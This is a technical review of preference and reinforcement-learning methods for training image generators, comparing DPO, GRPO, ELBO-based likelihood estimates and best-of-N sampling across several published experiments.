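*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with GRPO on Janus-Pro, using the same judge for both. Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text, so the likelihood of an image is easy to compute and neither loss needs to approximate it.

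DPO and GRPO used the same 5,600 prompts, four images per prompt and the same reward model. For DPO, the starting model generated all the images before training, and the best and worst of each set of four formed a pair. For GRPO, the current model generated the images during training. With HPS as the reward, DPO used 2.99 hours of computation and GRPO used 2.92.

The DPO data were fixed, but they came from the same model that DPO then trained. They therefore matched the policy at the first update and went out of date only gradually. This is a much milder test of stale data than training on Pick-a-Pic.

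The training prompts came from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of detailed descriptions with several objects and attributes. GenEval, which uses short template prompts, tested how well the gains carried over to a different kind of prompt.

| Reward used in training | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
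| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| Fine-tuned vision-language judge | 55.10 | 53.11 | not reported | not reported |
| T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

With every reward, DPO scored higher than GRPO on T2I-CompBench, by 5.0 points on average, but lower on GenEval, by about 1.3 points. When trained with HPS or ImageReward, DPO scored slightly below the starting model on GenEval.

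Tong and colleagues conclude that DPO is stronger on the kind of prompt it trained on and that GRPO generalises better. The first finding looks well supported, but the evidence for the second is weak. GenEval has 553 prompts, and with the usual four images per prompt, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points from chance alone. Changing the reward model also changed DPO's GenEval score by 2.7 points, twice the average gap between the two methods.

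DPO overtook GRPO on GenEval when Tong and colleagues added newly written prompts. With three times as many prompts and HPS as the reward, DPO scored 79.25 to GRPO's 78.21 on GenEval and kept its lead on T2I-CompBench, 54.30 to 51.11. A narrow set of prompts may have hurt DPO more than stale images did.

They also tested freshness by letting DPO renew its pairs after each round of training. Three renewals raised the T2I-CompBench score from 53.90 to 55.28, with most of the gain coming from the first. GenEval scores stayed between 77.3 and 78.2, below the 79.18 that GRPO reached after one ordinary run. Using three times as many prompts without renewal took the same computation as two renewals and gave DPO a higher GenEval score (79.25 against 78.16), but a slightly lower one on T2I-CompBench. Renewing the pairs appears to add little when the first ones already come from the model being trained.

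More extreme pairs did not help DPO either. When it used the best and worst of 16 images instead of four, its GenEval score fell to 75.30, well below the untrained model's, and its T2I-CompBench score fell by a point.

Tong and colleagues matched the two methods on computation but not on how far each moved the model from its starting point, the reference model. DPO may have moved it further, which would explain both its larger gains on familiar prompts and its small declines on unfamiliar ones. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the reference model would show whether their loss functions generalise differently.

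### The same fresh samples with different losses

If GRPO and DPO both train on fresh samples with the same judge, any difference must come from the update. Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *dFlowGRPO*, using FUDOKI, a discrete flow model. Like Janus-Pro, FUDOKI represents an image as tokens, but it revises them all in parallel over several steps. The training code can estimate the probability of each step, so both methods can work on the steps directly.

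Both runs used PickScore as the reward, eight sampling steps and no KL penalty. DPO's PickScore rose faster at first but began to fall steadily after about 700 updates. GRPO's continued to improve, rising from 20.87 to 23.00 in 6,300 updates.

This comparison has only one training curve for each method, and Wan and colleagues give no final score for DPO. They tried three values for GRPO's clipping range but took DPO's β from the Flow-GRPO paper, which used a different kind of generator. DPO also had no clipping, and its reference was the recent policy that had generated the samples, so nothing tied the model to the original. In earlier experiments with iterative DPO, the plain method was unstable. The decline could therefore reflect poor settings as much as a weakness of the pairwise loss.

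DPO's early lead also matters when computing time is limited. On eight H100 GPUs, 100 updates took 0.84 hours with DPO and 1.28 hours with GRPO. At those rates, the 700 updates before DPO's decline took about six hours, and GRPO's full run took about 80 hours. A developer with a small budget might sensibly choose DPO and stop early.

GRPO also beat online DPO in the Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO papers, though the DPO settings in the DanceGRPO paper are suspect. The image evidence therefore favours GRPO when the data are fresh, but it isn't clear that DPO was tuned as carefully as GRPO in any of these experiments.

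### The coverage argument

The theoretical case for fresh samples is about coverage, meaning which outputs the preference pairs include. DPO can learn that one output is better than another only if the data contain those outputs or similar ones. According to a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of an excellent response that never appears among the compared responses.

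The theorem can hold exactly only for a model that adjusts the probability of each output independently. In a real network the outputs share parameters, so an update that favours one sharp, well-composed image probably favours similar images too. The probability of an image that nobody compared can rise or fall without any label controlling the direction.

A second result in the paper describes where DPO ends up if training fully minimises the loss. Assuming that winners and losers are drawn independently, the trained policy is

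p_DPO(x | c) ∝ p_ref(x | c) · [ p_win(x | c) / p_lose(x | c) ]^(1/β)

Here p_win and p_lose are the distributions of winners and losers in the data. If some kind of image makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers, then at β = 1 DPO makes it three times as likely as under the reference model, before rescaling. For an image in neither group, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the data don't determine how its probability should change.

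Fresh sampling can gradually extend the training data's coverage. Suppose the starting model makes a very good image for some prompt once in 1,000 attempts. A stored set of eight samples has a 0.8% chance of including one. If training on decent images raises the rate to one in 50, a fresh set of eight has a 15% chance. When a set includes one, a judge can mark it as a winner, and the next update makes such images more common.

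But the policy can only sample images it already produces at least occasionally, while stored data from a stronger generator can include good images the policy would almost never produce. This is probably why fine-tuning on stored winners did so well on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In terms of coverage, fresh data is better when the policy is at least as good as its dataset, and stored data can be better when the policy is worse.

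*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also finds that, for language models, the quality of the winners matters much more than that of the losers. With the winners held fixed, changing the losers had little effect. The paper even shows that DPO with fixed winners and fresh losers is essentially fine-tuning on the winners. The reason is that the gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over a model's own outputs, is always zero:

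Σ p(x) · gradient of log p(x) = gradient of Σ p(x) = gradient of 1 = 0

When the losers come from the current policy, their term therefore averages to zero, leaving only the term that raises the probability of the winners. This is exact at the first update, when every pair has the same weight, and approximate afterwards.

SePPO, an image method, allows a rough check of the theory because it keeps a dataset's preferred images and replaces the rejected ones with samples from earlier checkpoints. In tests by Hu and colleagues, its average win rate on Pick-a-Pic prompts was 75.6%, not far above the 71.4% for fine-tuning on the stored preferred images. SePPO used different training settings, so this result is only loosely consistent with the theory.

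However, losers matter a great deal when the winners are weak. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of fresh winners for fine-tuning and for DPO, and DPO's average was 24 points higher. DiffusionNFT collapsed without its low-reward images. The minor role of losers in language models may therefore not carry over to images.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how fresh the training responses were while keeping the judge the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses generated by a second copy of the model, and updated that copy with the latest weights after every s training updates. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the weights are never copied. They call the settings in between, where the generator lags by a limited number of updates, semi-online.

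They ran separate experiments on mathematics, where a program checks the answer, and on general instructions, where a reward model scores the response. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and scores on two tests of general instructions judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
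| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not reported | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

In these experiments, using fresh responses clearly mattered more than changing the loss. Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500, 22 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Replacing online DPO with GRPO changed the Math500 score by less than its standard error, lowered AlpacaEval by 5 points and raised Arena-Hard by 4.

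On mathematics, data that lagged by 100 updates worked as well as fully fresh data. On general instructions, a lag of five or ten updates was short enough for AlpacaEval, but a lag of ten lowered the Arena-Hard score by about 7 points. A lag of 100 made training on general instructions unstable. This is not surprising, since the training set had only 1,000 prompts and 32 updates covered all of them.

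Semi-online training makes the computation easier to organise. The generator does not change between refreshes, so many machines can generate and evaluate responses in parallel without waiting for the next update. The benefit is larger when sampling takes more compute.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether using only two responses per prompt hurts DPO's performance. They paired every correct answer to a mathematics problem with every incorrect one and averaged the DPO loss over all the pairs. This made no substantial difference compared with using one randomly chosen pair, and neither did adding the GRPO loss. But the rewards only marked answers as right or wrong, so using a single pair loses less information than it would with graded image scores.

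These comparisons do not cleanly separate the effect of the data from the effect of the loss, because in some runs the reference model was updated along with the generator, which changed the objective as well as the data. On mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed during online DPO made the responses collapse to very short ones, and the reward fell too.

### How much of the gain comes from the judge

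Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, suspected that part of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO comes from the judge that labels new responses. They gave both methods the same stored comparisons of text responses. Iterative DPO first trained a separate preference model on those comparisons, then used it to label new responses over three rounds. A larger reward model, standing in for people, labeled the stored comparisons and graded the results.

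The judge in the iterative process learned about preferences only from the stored pairs, so the process added no new information about them. Iterative DPO still had a higher average win rate than offline DPO, 72.7% against 63.3%.

To see what the preference model contributed, Zhang and colleagues kept the stored responses and changed only the labels. Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain. Their method, preference distillation, mixes in the probability q that the preference model assigns to the winner. With M for the scaled margin in the DPO loss, the extra term is

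L_soft = −q · log σ(M) − (1 − q) · log σ(−M)

If q is 0.7, this term is smallest at M = log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and reduces the margin if it grows beyond that. The ordinary DPO loss would keep increasing the margin indefinitely, even for a pair that people found hard to choose between.

Distillation raised the average win rate to 68.0%, closing half of the gap without generating any new responses. It took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as comparable to iterative DPO. That is fair for comparisons with the starting model's responses, where distillation won 83% of the time and iterative DPO won 84%. Against the preferred responses in the dataset, iterative DPO was well ahead, at 61% to 53%.

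The separate preference model helps because it generalises better than the policy's implicit reward. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the policy could memorise the flipped labels but the preference model could not, although both used the same underlying network. A model that cannot memorise random labels is less likely to learn labelling errors in real data.

Iterative DPO does worse than offline DPO when the judge mislabels enough of the preferences. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still had the higher win rate, at 54% compared with 49% for offline DPO. With 45% flipped, its win rate was 11%, compared with 38% for offline DPO, and it got worse with every round.

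### What carries over to image generators

The finding that samples need not be perfectly fresh probably carries over to image generation. In the Flow-GRPO paper's comparison, the generator for online DPO lagged by up to 40 updates, and Wan and colleagues refreshed theirs every 48. Both methods are semi-online by Lanchantin and colleagues' definition. DiffusionNFT even worked best when its generator lagged somewhat behind the policy. Image developers could gain more from a lag than text developers, since each image needs dozens of network evaluations before anyone can judge it.

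The judge probably matters here too, because the comparison by Hu and colleagues has the same confound. Direct evidence for this is weak. Lu and colleagues used a scorer's ratings to weaken training on pairs that were nearly tied, and that change alone improved FLUX.1-dev only slightly.

The near tie between online DPO and GRPO on text is harder to transfer to image diffusion models. Language models have exact likelihoods, which diffusion models usually lack. Half of the text evidence also used right-or-wrong rewards, while most image rewards are graded. The image experiments that used fresh data for both methods point towards GRPO rather than a tie.

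| Comparison | Data or judge changed? | Loss or reference model changed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored or fresh pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Both | No | Fresh pairs ahead by 9.8 points in average win rate |
| Online DPO or Diff.-NPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No | Yes | Diff.-NPO ahead by 3.7 points in average win rate |
| DPO or GRPO, Janus-Pro | Data | Yes | DPO ahead by 5.0 points on T2I-CompBench, GRPO by 1.3 on GenEval |
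| Online DPO or GRPO, FUDOKI | No | Yes | DPO ahead early, GRPO later |
| Offline or online DPO, language model | Data | In some runs | Online DPO ahead by 5 to 22 points |
| Online DPO or GRPO, language model | No | Yes | Mixed, differences of up to 5 points |

For language models, most of the online advantage comes from the new samples and their judge, and little comes from the loss. For images, the best single estimate comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, where fresh data and a new judge together added 9.8 points, compared with 3.7 from a better objective. If the judge accounted for half of the 9.8 points, as in the text experiment by Zhang and colleagues, fresh images would account for about 5 points. This is a guess based on one old generator.

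The choice of loss seems to matter more for how long training can continue. On FUDOKI, DPO learned quickly and then deteriorated. On Janus-Pro, it gained more than GRPO on familiar prompts, but with two of the rewards it scored below the original model on unfamiliar ones. Both results are consistent with DPO making fast early progress but needing to be either stopped early or constrained more strongly.

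### How developers combine the two

Some developers use both kinds of training in sequence. The Chinese company Meituan trained LongCat-Image, an image generator released in December 2025, with large-scale DPO and then a small online stage. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar order for an open-weight image generator, with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning. Krea 2 ranked in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis text-to-image leaderboard when it was released.

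Running DPO before online reinforcement learning makes sense given the experiments. DPO can deliver the early, fast improvement using updates that need little compute and images that may come from other models. By the time the more compute-intensive online stage begins, the policy produces good images more often, so each group of samples gives the judge images worth rewarding. This does not show that both stages are necessary, however. Qwen-Image-2.0 went from supervised fine-tuning straight to online reinforcement learning, and ERNIE-Image relied on a DPO stage with human labels.

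## Does the choice of loss matter, or how likelihood is estimated?

Papers on online reinforcement learning for image generators usually present a new loss, but their methods often also change how training images are generated and how their likelihood is estimated. DiffusionNFT, for example, dropped Flow-GRPO's random sampler and step probabilities as well as its loss, so it's impossible to tell from the published scores which change helped. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They concluded that the likelihood estimate matters most and the loss matters little, though their results support the conclusion about the loss better than the one about the likelihood estimate.

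### Two estimates and a plain policy gradient

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded images more likely, so it needs some figure for the log-likelihood of a finished image x_0. The path-based estimate adds up the log-probabilities of the steps that the sampler took:

log p(x_0 | c) ≈ Σ_i log p( x_(t_(i−1)) | x_(t_i), c )

This estimate requires a random sampler and stored intermediate images. Flow-GRPO uses a variant with a separate probability ratio for each step instead of one for the whole path.

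The ELBO-based estimate needs only the finished image. It adds fresh noise ε to the image and measures how well the model predicts the velocity:

log p(x_0 | c) ≈ −E [ w(t) · ‖ v̂(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0) ‖² ] + constant, with x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

The constant doesn't affect training, and w(t) sets the weight of each noise level. As with DiffusionNFT, developers can use any sampler, because training doesn't depend on the sampling path.

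Choi and colleagues put both estimates into a plain policy gradient, which maximises

E [ ρ · A · log p(x_0 | c) ] − β · KL, with A = R − mean of R

The ratio ρ compares the current policy's likelihood with that of the policy that generated the image. Training treats it as a constant that corrects for slightly outdated samples. Unlike GRPO, this objective has no clipping and doesn't divide the advantage A by the rewards' standard deviation. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 therefore give advantages of only ±0.005, where GRPO would give ±1. Choi and colleagues also turned off classifier-free guidance when generating the training images, as DiffusionNFT does.

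They compare this objective with GRPO and with two new losses, PEPG and PAR, which add a penalty for moving too far from the most recent policy. They prove that the plain gradient, PEPG and PAR all have the same ideal solution, the reward-weighted version of the reference model. DPO also starts from this solution.

### What changed the results

All the runs in this table used GenEval as the only training reward.

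| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Path | Random | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.83 |
| Plain policy gradient | Path | Random, with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 1.15 |
| Plain policy gradient | ELBO | Random | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.75 |
| Plain policy gradient | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.77 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Random | 0.96 | 23.25 | 1.35 |
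| PEPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.85 | 1.26 |
| PAR | ELBO | Random | 0.94 | 22.79 | 1.16 |
| PAR | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.97 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.94 | 22.45 | 1.03 |

With the ELBO and the deterministic sampler, all four losses reached a GenEval score between 0.94 and 0.96. Their PickScores differ by about half a point, but PickScore varied with a standard deviation of 0.35 when Choi and colleagues repeated the PEPG run three times. The losses differ more with the random sampler, where GenEval ranges from 0.90 to 0.96. However, the PEPG run with that sampler made two updates per batch of images and the other two runs made one, so the loss may not explain the larger difference.

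Using the ELBO does not by itself improve the final score. With the plain policy gradient, the random sampler and no guidance, the path-based estimate reached 0.92 and the ELBO 0.90. The ELBO's advantage is speed. PEPG with the ELBO and the deterministic sampler reached 0.95 in about 90 GPU-hours, while Flow-GRPO took 423. Choi and colleagues describe this as 4.6 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO and twice that of DiffusionNFT. The plain policy gradient with the path-based estimate took about 750 GPU-hours, but its listed score is only 0.93, so it may not have reached the target.

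Much of the speedup comes from the sampler. The ELBO let the policy learn from fewer prompts than the path-based estimate did. But with the random sampler, which needed 40 steps to make a usable image, the ELBO was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. The deterministic sampler needed 10 steps and raised this to 4.68 times. The likelihood estimate is the most important choice mainly because the ELBO allows a faster sampler.

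Choi and colleagues report an improvement from 0.24 to 0.95, where 0.24 is again the untuned model's score without guidance. According to the paper's appendix, however, the GenEval tests used guidance at a strength of 4.5. If that includes the tests of the trained models, the fair starting point is 0.63, the untuned model's score with guidance, and training raised the score by 0.32 instead of 0.71.

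### Why the sampling path is a noisy guide

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, explain why the path-based estimate learns slowly. They prove that making a denoising step more likely amounts to ordinary diffusion training with a noisier target. Ordinary training pulls the prediction towards the finished image, whereas the step probability pulls it towards the next, still noisy, image. On average, both point the same way. But for a step from noise level t to a lower level s, the noisy target adds this much variance in each dimension:

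extra variance = (1 − t)² · s² / ( t² · [ t² · (1 − s)² − s² · (1 − t)² ] )

Shorter steps add more variance: a step from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 3.2, and a step from 0.5 to 0.49 adds 48. After a short step, the next image differs from the current one mostly by random noise, so it carries little information about the direction to the finished image. If the target is the finished image, the step ends at s = 0 and the extra variance vanishes. The proof leaves out the errors that come from samplers taking steps of finite length.

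Xue, Ge and colleagues propose AWM, which applies the ordinary flow-matching loss to finished images and multiplies it by the advantage. They report a GenEval score of 0.985 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and say AWM matched Flow-GRPO's 0.95 in about one-sixteenth of the GPU-hours.

AWM scored 0.89 when Choi and colleagues ran it. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it at 0.95, with a warning that its figures come from the original papers, which used different test conditions. These two AWM scores differ by more than the scores of the four losses do. Choi and colleagues trained AWM for 200 updates and their own method for 720, which may explain part of the difference.

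### V-GRPO: the pretraining loss inside GRPO

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *V-GRPO*, keep GRPO's loss and change only the likelihood estimate. They use the model's pretraining loss L, measured on the finished image, as a negative log-likelihood. GRPO's probability ratio then becomes

ρ = exp( L_old(x_0) − L(x_0) )

where L_old is the loss of the policy that generated the image. Earlier attempts to use this kind of estimate for images had done badly, and a direct implementation also failed here, with unstable training and poor results.

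Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to variance in the estimate. The pretraining loss depends heavily on the noise level, so estimating it at a few random levels can give one image mostly large errors and another mostly small ones. Larger errors produce larger gradients, so the first image affects the policy more, for reasons unrelated to its reward.

The first remedy is to test every image in a group with the same noise levels and the same noise, which makes the estimates comparable. The second is to divide the range of noise levels into equal intervals and draw one level from each, so that every estimate covers the whole range. The third is to divide the squared error by the average absolute error. If one image has errors of 0.2 everywhere and another has 0.1, their squared errors differ by a factor of four before this division and a factor of two after it. Together these changes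 reduced the relative spread of the estimates within a group from 0.170 to 0.038.

V-GRPO also limits the size of each update, by a method that depends on the training run. Clipping the ratio was usually enough. With only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, Tang and colleagues limit the advantage itself:

A_soft = η · tanh( A / η )

A single success among 24 images can produce an advantage of 4.8. Setting η = 3 reduces that to about 2.8 but hardly changes an advantage of 0.2.

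On FLUX.1-dev, V-GRPO beat MixGRPO on all four scorers used as training rewards, including ImageReward, where it scored 1.749 to MixGRPO's 1.629. It matched MixGRPO's average score in half as many iterations. These gains are weak evidence of better images, because the same scorers were used for training and testing. To limit reward exploitation, Tang and colleagues followed MixGRPO in using the original model for the last 20% of the denoising steps during testing.

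The comparison with DiffusionNFT used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and five rewards. V-GRPO made 580 updates and DiffusionNFT about 1,700.

| Method | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 1.49 |
| V-GRPO | 0.91 | 0.91 | 23.50 | 0.341 | 1.52 |

Tang and colleagues call this a threefold speed-up, based on the number of updates rather than hours. Each V-GRPO update also needed less than half as many network evaluations, so the reduction in computation may be larger.

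### When the stand-in is a valid likelihood

Han, Sun and Lin (2026), in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?*, work out how far the ELBO-style estimate is from the true likelihood of an image. For flow matching with straight paths, they prove that

−log p(x_0) = entropy + weighted velocity error + interior gap + boundary gap

The entropy is a known constant. The interior gap measures a mismatch between the model's velocities and the slope of its log-density. The boundary gap appears because the calculation stops just before the noise reaches zero, and shrinks as the stopping point approaches zero. The velocity error can exactly replace the negative log-likelihood, up to the constant, only if the two gaps cancel.

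If the training data are fixed, training has fully converged and the weight is w(t) = (1 − t)/t, the interior gap is zero for every image. The ordinary weight of 1 does not guarantee this, and neither weight guarantees it while the model is still learning.

GRPO needs the ratio between a new policy and an old one, so the gaps under the two policies have to cancel for every image. Training does not ensure this. Han, Sun and Lin give an example in which a model generates points in a round cloud, and an update adds a swirl around the centre to the velocity field. The swirl moves individual points but leaves the cloud as a whole unchanged, so the true ratio is 1 everywhere. But the velocity error at the centre grows, and for a swirl of strength 1 the estimated ratio there is about e^(−1/3), or 0.72.

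Training can succeed even when the likelihood estimates are very inaccurate. In a one-dimensional test, the policy reached a reward of 0.995 although the estimated log-ratio was wrong by 7.9 on average, a factor of about 2,700. In 32 dimensions, it reached 0.910 with an average log-ratio error of 1,383. These errors are in the ratio between the trained policy and the starting model. Each update instead uses the ratio between the trained policy and a more recent "old policy", for which the error is smaller. When Han, Sun and Lin never refreshed the old policy, no run reached a reward of 0.90. Clipping can also help, because it stops a badly wrong ratio from giving one image a huge weight.

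The theoretically correct weight, (1 − t)/t, did worse than the ordinary one in 32 dimensions, with a reward of 0.209 compared with 0.910. Experiments on real image generators gave similar results. In tests by Choi and colleagues, it was the only one of three weightings that did not train stably and well, and Xue, Ge and colleagues got better results with a weight of 1 or t. The correct weight is 9 at a noise level of 0.1 and only 0.11 at 0.9, so training concentrates on nearly clean images. A steadier training signal and a faster sampler therefore probably explain the success of ELBO-based methods better than an accurate likelihood does.

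According to *GDSD* (2026), bias in the likelihood estimate can still make training collapse in diffusion language models.

### The same quantity in DPO and reinforcement learning

Diffusion-DPO's loss already replaces a log-likelihood ratio with the reference model's denoising error minus the policy's, e_ref(x) − e(x), just as V-GRPO uses L_old − L.

The updates are also alike. Suppose a group contains only two images and the better one has an advantage of a and the other −a. With the ELBO and fresh samples, and leaving out the KL penalty, the plain policy gradient reduces the loss along

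a · [ gradient of e(x_w) − gradient of e(x_l) ]

The Diffusion-DPO gradient is the same expression with a = s · σ(−s·m), where m is the margin and s is the scale. The step size therefore depends on how well the policy already separates the pair, rather than on the rewards as in reinforcement learning. The main remaining differences are which images each method trains on and how many it compares at once.

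Given this similarity, some improvements should carry over. For example, developers using DPO can test both images in a pair with the same noise, as V-GRPO does for a whole group. The inaccuracy probably carries over too. DPO with a frozen reference model compares the policy with an increasingly distant one, which may be another reason why moving reference models improved results on fixed pairs.

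Some researchers now leave likelihood out of the derivation. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, start from a weighted regression on finished images:

L_RVM = ½ · E [ r · ‖ v − u ‖² + β(r) · ‖ v − v_anchor ‖² ]

Here u is the true velocity for the noised image and r is a reward weight that can be negative. The second term keeps the policy's velocity v close to an anchor, such as the original model's prediction. Choi, Guo and colleagues show that DiffusionNFT is a special case of this loss, and that AWM makes the same updates if the anchor and weights are chosen suitably. In the legible-text test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method scored 0.95 and PEPG 0.94. Several of these researchers had earlier called likelihood estimation the dominant factor, and now criticise ELBO-based ratios as biased and noisy.

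In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) also fit many methods into one framework. They find that the methods differ mainly in how they estimate the direction of higher reward and how strongly they train at each noise level, and that some additional mechanisms bring no clear benefit. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from a single objective and derives both path-based methods and methods that use finished images.

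The methods share a common form but are not interchangeable. In the FlowCPO paper, Han and colleagues classify Flow-GRPO as minimising reverse KL and DiffusionNFT as minimising forward KL, so the two could converge to different policies even with the same rewards.

### How far results on one base model reach

There is good evidence that a simple objective is enough for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to reach a high GenEval score. A plain policy gradient, without clipping or reward scaling, did as well as GRPO. Choi and colleagues also used PEPG to raise FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.93, but they did not compare losses on that model.

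V-GRPO's tests suggest that training is more sensitive to these choices on FLUX.1-dev than on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, removing any one of the three variance reductions made little difference. On FLUX.1-dev, training became unstable without shared noise or without evenly spread noise levels. It also failed to converge when Tang and colleagues estimated each likelihood from two noise samples instead of four, although Choi and colleagues had needed only one on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Choi and colleagues had also found clipping unnecessary, but on FLUX.1-dev it prevented sudden jumps in the loss that a KL penalty did not. Tang and colleagues used different rewards and batch sizes for the two models, so the base model may not be the only cause. A developer with a new generator can reasonably start with a simple loss, but may need to add clipping and more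 noise samples.

GenEval also separates good methods poorly, since most now score near the top of the scale. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares models that had all reached about 0.95 on GenEval. Flow-GRPO, the slower, path-based method, kept the most variety, scoring 0.224 on one measure where higher is better, compared with 0.151 for DiffusionNFT and 0.124 for AWM. But Flow-GRPO also trains with guidance and a KL penalty towards the original model, so its likelihood estimate may not be the reason.

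## Training compared with picking the best of several samples

All the methods so far change the generator's weights. Best-of-N sampling instead leaves them unchanged, generates N images for each prompt and keeps the best one. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes this as remarkably strong in practice but fundamentally inefficient, since every prompt requires computing N images and all but one are discarded.

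Best-of-N also helps show what training did to a model. If a set of ten images from the untuned model usually contains a correct one, and a single image from the trained model is correct about as often, training has mostly made existing successes more frequent. Training has probably added a new ability if the trained model produces a correct image where a thousand images from the untuned model include none.

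The result of best-of-N depends on the picker, the person or program that chooses the image. A related measure, pass@k, leaves the picker out. It is the chance that at least one of k images is correct, which is what best-of-k would achieve with a perfect picker. If m of n sampled images are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of k-image subsets that contain no correct image. With 4 correct images out of 32, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 70%.

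Two studies from November 2026 apply these measures to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and to the released version that Flow-GRPO had trained for GenEval.

### One trained image against sixteen untuned ones

For *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts in the style of GenEval. Of these, 258 contain harder combinations of objects the training reward could recognise, and 140 contain everyday objects it could not, such as crowns. Bhatnagar fixed the main test in a written plan before generating any test images. The untuned model would generate 16 images, a vision-language model would pick one, and that image would be compared with a single image from the trained model. The plan is a time-stamped file in a private repository, not a public registration, but it still guards against choosing the test after seeing the results.

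The picker was an 8-billion-parameter model that answered one yes-or-no question per image, whether it showed what the prompt described. Two other programs judged the images. One was a different vision-language model that answered separate questions about objects and counts, and the other was an object detector that applied GenEval's rules. An image counted as correct only if both accepted it.

| What the user receives | Correct, by both automatic judges |
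|---|---|
| One untuned image | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 untuned images, picked by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16 untuned images, picked by the vision-language model | 58.8% |
| One trained image | 68.0% |
| Best of 16 untuned images, perfect picker | 75.6% |
| Best of 16 trained images, picked by the vision-language model | 77.8% |

Picking the best of 16 images from the untuned model scored 9.3 points lower than taking one image from the trained model (95% interval, 5.7 to 12.8 points). By these judges' scores, most of the shortfall came from the picker. The 16 images included a correct one for 75.6% of prompts, but the picker chose a correct one for only 58.8%. A perfect picker would have needed about 7.5 images from the untuned model to match one from the trained model. Doubling the number of images to 32 raised the actual picker's success rate only to 60.3%.

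Because the two automatic judges disagreed about the size of the gap, Bhatnagar also asked people to judge the images without knowing which model had made each one. In a first check, they found best-of-16 correct for 70.4% of prompts and the trained model correct for 75.9%, a gap of 5.5 points. A second check on newly drawn images gave a gap of 6.5 points. With a 38-billion-parameter picker, the gap was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

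These averages combine very different results for prompts that ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another, and for the rest. About a fifth of the prompts ask for a position. The next table shows the picked image's lead over a single image from the trained model, in percentage points, based on human judgments.

| Who picked, and from how many untuned images | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
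|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, 16 images, first check | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 16 images, second check | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter model, 16 images | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| A person, 8 images | +10.0 | −40.5 |

In the last row, a person looked through up to eight images from the untuned model for a correct one. On position prompts, people found one 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. On prompts that didn't specify a position, three images from the untuned model were enough to match one from the trained model. People may have been slightly lenient towards the untuned model because they judged a series of images for the same prompt. If so, the true gap on position prompts is larger.

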